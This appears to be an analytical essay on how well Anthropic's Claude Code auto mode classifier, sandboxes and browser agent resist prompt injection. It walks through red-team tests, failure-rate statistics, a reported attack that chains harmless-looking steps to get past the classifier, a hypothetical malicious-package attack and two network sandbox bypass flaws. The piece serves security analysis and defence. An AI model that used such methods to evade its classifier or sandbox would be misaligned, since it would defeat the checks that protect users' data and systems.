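Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, Anthropic commissioned a test from a company called Trajectory Labs. The test had 72 scenarios that Anthropic did not see in advance, and Trajectory Labs ran each one ten times. The attacks attempted harms such as financial fraud and the theft of data and login details. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a similar mode of OpenAI's programming agent.

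The testers had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the attacks were new to every model in the comparison, but nobody had adapted them to those models. Even with auto mode off and no other safeguards, the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. The test is good evidence that these models resist attacks designed for an older one. It is much weaker evidence about auto mode, because almost no attacks succeeded without it.

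Anthropic's other studies tested the auto mode classifier more directly. In one, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks while the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In another, Apollo Research, a UK safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic cautions that the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

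If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the 95% upper bound on the true rate at about 0.4%, because a higher rate would produce 720 straight failures less than 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this bound. But ten runs of one scenario repeat much the same attack and are likely to have similar results, as the computer use test showed. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the bound is about 4%. The appropriate bound lies between these figures, probably closer to 4% because successes cluster so strongly by scenario. The same calculation gives a bound of about 2.3% for Opus 5's zero successes across 129 browser environments.

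Both calculations assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* tells users that the rate for Opus 4.8 is below 0.08% but that new attacks may fall outside the company's evaluations. Rehberger's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) later reported success rates of 60–80% against Opus 5 in auto mode, based on a small sample.

### Text that users paste in

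Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model was worse at resisting malicious instructions in text that users paste in themselves.

The browser and auto mode rates would not reveal such a weakness. In its July card, Anthropic defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, and its probes scan those results. Pasted text reaches Claude in the user's own message, as the malicious prompt did in Anthropic's internal exercise of February 2026.

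## What Anthropic says about whether the problem can be fixed

Even when no attack succeeds in a test, whether Anthropic has fixed prompt injection depends on what "fixed" means. It can mean that a vendor has closed one exit channel, as Anthropic did when it made Cowork reject uploads that used an attacker's key. It can also mean that attacks fail so often that people can reasonably accept the remaining risk, or that the vendor has ensured no attack of this kind can succeed, as programmers did with SQL injection.

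Closing one channel for leaking data is quick, and the fix is easy to check, but every other channel stays open. A low attack success rate covers all channels at once, but only for the kinds of attack that testers tried, and somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable. A guarantee would remove these limits, but nobody has found one for a model that reads instructions and data in a single stream.

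### A low enough rate

Most of Anthropic's statements are about how often attacks succeed. When it began piloting the browser extension in August 2025, Anthropic wrote that some vulnerabilities "remain to be fixed" before it could release the extension generally. It wanted to study more kinds of attack and get the success rates "much closer to zero", but did not name a target. In the meantime, it looked for testers without safety-critical or sensitive setups and advised them not to use Claude on sites with financial, legal or medical information.

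That November Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and said that no browser agent was immune. It wrote that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. It hoped that agents would one day handle high-value tasks "without significant prompt injection risk", a goal that again allows for some successful attacks. In the same post it opened the extension to all Max plan subscribers, so it evidently thought those users could accept a meaningful risk.

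When Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026, it told users that it had built "sophisticated defenses" but that agent safety was "still an active area of development in the industry" (Fortune, 2026). This was true of the industry, but the leak that PromptArmor demonstrated two days later used a channel that Anthropic already knew about and could close without new research.

The boldest claim came in July 2026, when Willison asked two members of the Claude Code team, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, how to run the agent safely. Wu recommended auto mode and said "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". According to the transcript in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Wu had just said that Anthropic commissioned outside attackers to trick Claude Code and had "mitigated every single issue that they found", so "every attack" most naturally means every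 attack those people found. When Willison called this a big claim, Wu added that auto mode "doesn't catch 100% of things" and that saying it did would be "way too strong a claim". Wu's position was that the risks of prompt injection and exfiltration were far lower with auto mode than with an average human reviewer.

Shihipar set a higher standard, saying that auto mode "has to be basically flawless" for Claude to work unattended over long periods. In March Anthropic had written that the classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable". Both statements can be right, because Anthropic had started using auto mode more widely. In March it was offering auto mode mainly to developers who had switched off all permission checks, and almost any classifier improves on that. By July it was also using auto mode in Claude Tag, an agent that works in a company's Slack channels and takes requests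 from people there. The more an agent does unattended, and the more people can write to it, the lower the failure rate has to be.

In August Anthropic wrote that auto mode relies on classifiers and so "does not eliminate risk". It still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. When it made the browser extension generally available that month, Anthropic called prompt injection "a moving target" and said only that its approach defended against "current attacks".

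Anthropic does not say in any of these statements what rate it considers acceptable, but its release decisions give a rough idea. It gave the extension to 1,000 testers when the measured rate was 11.2%, to all Max subscribers when the rate for its best model was 1.4%, and to every paying customer when the rate for its newest models was 0.3% or less. The tests changed between releases, so these figures are not directly comparable.

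### A limit on the damage

In its May 2026 post on containment, Anthropic divided the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and classifiers reduce the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but by May such access was routine. If the possible damage grows faster than the success rate of attacks falls, the risk increases even while every published rate improves.

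Anthropic also states the limits of its defences most plainly in this post, writing that protection in the model layer "will never be 100% effective". That layer consists of training, standing instructions, probes and classifiers, which are all probabilistic and will sometimes fail. Anthropic therefore recommends designing containment first and shaping the model's behaviour second, so that a hard limit remains if the other defences fail.

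This is as close as Anthropic comes to calling the problem unfixable, and the claim covers only one layer of defence. Anthropic does not say in any of these statements that prompt injection is unfixable in principle, nor does it promise a complete fix. The employee who wanted to title the August announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta" went further than the announcement did.

Containment can provide a guarantee, but only for data that stays outside the sandbox. It protects the data Claude needs for a task much less well. An agent that summarises contracts has to read them, and Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could still damage whatever is in the folder a Cowork user has shared.

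The containment also has to work, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox, which is supposed to stop connections to unapproved addresses. The first made a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allow all of it, until Anthropic released a fix in November 2025. The second let an attacker pass off an unapproved address as an approved one. Anthropic fixed it on 31 March 2026, three days before Aonan Guan reported it, and said its own team had already found it. Guan complained that the release notes did not mention the flaw.

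Such bugs are still easier to fix than a model's tendency to follow hidden text, because engineers can find the faulty line, correct it and check that the same trick no longer works. Anthropic also noticed that its own failures had come from components it had built itself, not from the widely used isolation software. That suggests building as few custom components as possible.

### The case against relying on a classifier

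Rehberger and Willison agree with Anthropic that defences in the model will always miss something, but they are less willing to rely on them. In *NEW IMPORTANT INSTRUCTIONS*, a set of conference slides, Rehberger (2024) told developers that there was no deterministic solution (one that works every time) and that "there might never be one". He still listed partial defences, including content filters and a second model to check the first, which is roughly how auto mode works. But he also told developers not to trust a model's output blindly and to give the model as few privileges as possible.

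This caution rests on the difference between accidents and attacks. If Claude sometimes deletes files by mistake, a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands prevents most of the harm. But an attacker who practises in advance can find the commands the classifier misses and use only those. The classifier's average on a list of test commands is therefore a poor guide to how well it will stop an attacker.

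When auto mode became the default, Willison described an attack that he was not sure how any version of it could prevent. A malicious software package could come with instructions to download a second package before running its tests, and the second package could steal the user's data. Developers follow instructions like these every day. Willison had predicted a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents in 2026, a reference to the space shuttle lost in 1986, and wrote that he would dearly like to be wrong.

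By the end of August, Willison had concluded that the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker is in a sandbox. He endorsed Rehberger's advice to restrict the agent's network access, monitor what it does, and block its access to passwords, keys and home directories.

### What people do instead

In its best reply, Anthropic compares auto mode with how people otherwise use Claude Code in practice, since many will not do the work of maintaining a sandbox. It regards sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access weakens the isolation.

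According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but they seem to stop reading the requests for individual commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off altogether.

The study of 1,053 paid testers supports this reply. The testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed, which implies that 110 got past both. Adding a typical human reviewer to auto mode would therefore have reduced the share of missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers also became less careful as they went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas auto mode's performance did not change.

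The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

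This is good evidence that auto mode does better than the average person clicking through prompts. It doesn't answer Willison's example, because the testers and the classifier each had to recognise a single, clearly dangerous command, and his example contains no such command.

### The report that Anthropic closed

Later in August, Rehberger showed that a chain of individually harmless steps could lead Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute an attacker's code. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he ran each of three variants five times, and each succeeded in three or four runs (60% to 80%). He considered the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive.

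Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. It closed his report as "Informative", according to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Bug bounty programmes use this label for reports that contain useful information but do not call for a fix. The best-known line from the response, which describes auto mode as "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee", is Rehberger's paraphrase and not Anthropic's text. The Register also covered the finding and asked Anthropic for comment, but got no reply.

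According to Crosley, Anthropic argued in August that the real boundary is isolation by the operating system together with control of network traffic. The Next Web attributes this argument to Rehberger instead. Crosley's paraphrase is believable because Anthropic had published much the same view in May, when it described auto mode in a footnote as "one layer of defense-in-depth inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one".

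On 30 August Willison added a correction to his post about the attack after a reader pointed out that it was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison called it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's environment causes the harm. Rehberger's result does not contradict the zero successes in 720 attempts that Anthropic had published, because that test covered only prompt injection.

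The distinction doesn't help a user whose computer has run an attacker's code, but it partly explains why auto mode did badly. The classifier compares each action with what the user asked for, and here each step looked like a reasonable way to do the task. In a few runs Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

### Auto mode as the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March and recorded its general release on 10 July. On 14 August, Anthropic began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans. On 22 October, eight weeks after Rehberger's finding became public, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

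A best-effort check can be a sensible default if it replaces something worse, and the evidence suggests that it does for most users. The exception is people who read every command carefully. Anthropic said in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for them, and they can still switch back to manual approval.

Anthropic's decision to close Rehberger's report is harder to reconcile with auto mode being the default. Its bug bounty policy counts a way around Claude Code's permission prompt as a vulnerability, but makes users who switch on automatic acceptance of edits responsible for some of what follows. That is reasonable for a setting that people choose. However, auto mode now replaces the prompt for people who haven't chosen a setting, and Anthropic treated a way around it as expected behaviour. These users now have a check that works better on average, but Anthropic has not committed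 to defending it as it did the prompt.

If isolation is the real boundary, Anthropic should also switch it on with auto mode, or at least tell users they need it. In its August announcement, Anthropic recommended manual review for high-stakes changes but did not mention a sandbox. In the October notice at the top of the same page, it tells users that "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked". In the study further down the page, 11% of the dangerous commands would have gone ahead.

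Auto mode can also loosen an existing sandbox. Shihipar told Willison that when something in Claude Code, such as a network request, needs to get out of the sandbox, auto mode can allow it if it judges that the request makes sense. This is convenient, but it makes the sandbox's limits depend on a classifier's judgment. In Cowork's original design, no component could grant such an exception.

A mistake by the classifier can do more harm in some apps than in others. In claude.ai and Cowork, Claude runs code inside a container or a virtual machine, which restricts what an attacker can reach. The browser extension uses the user's existing logins. Limits on which sites it may open help, but an agent with access to someone's email can read and send messages as that person. Anthropic says that where containment is unavailable, defences in the model have to "pick up the slack". The safety of a user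 who gives Claude access to their inbox therefore depends mostly on how rarely attacks succeed.
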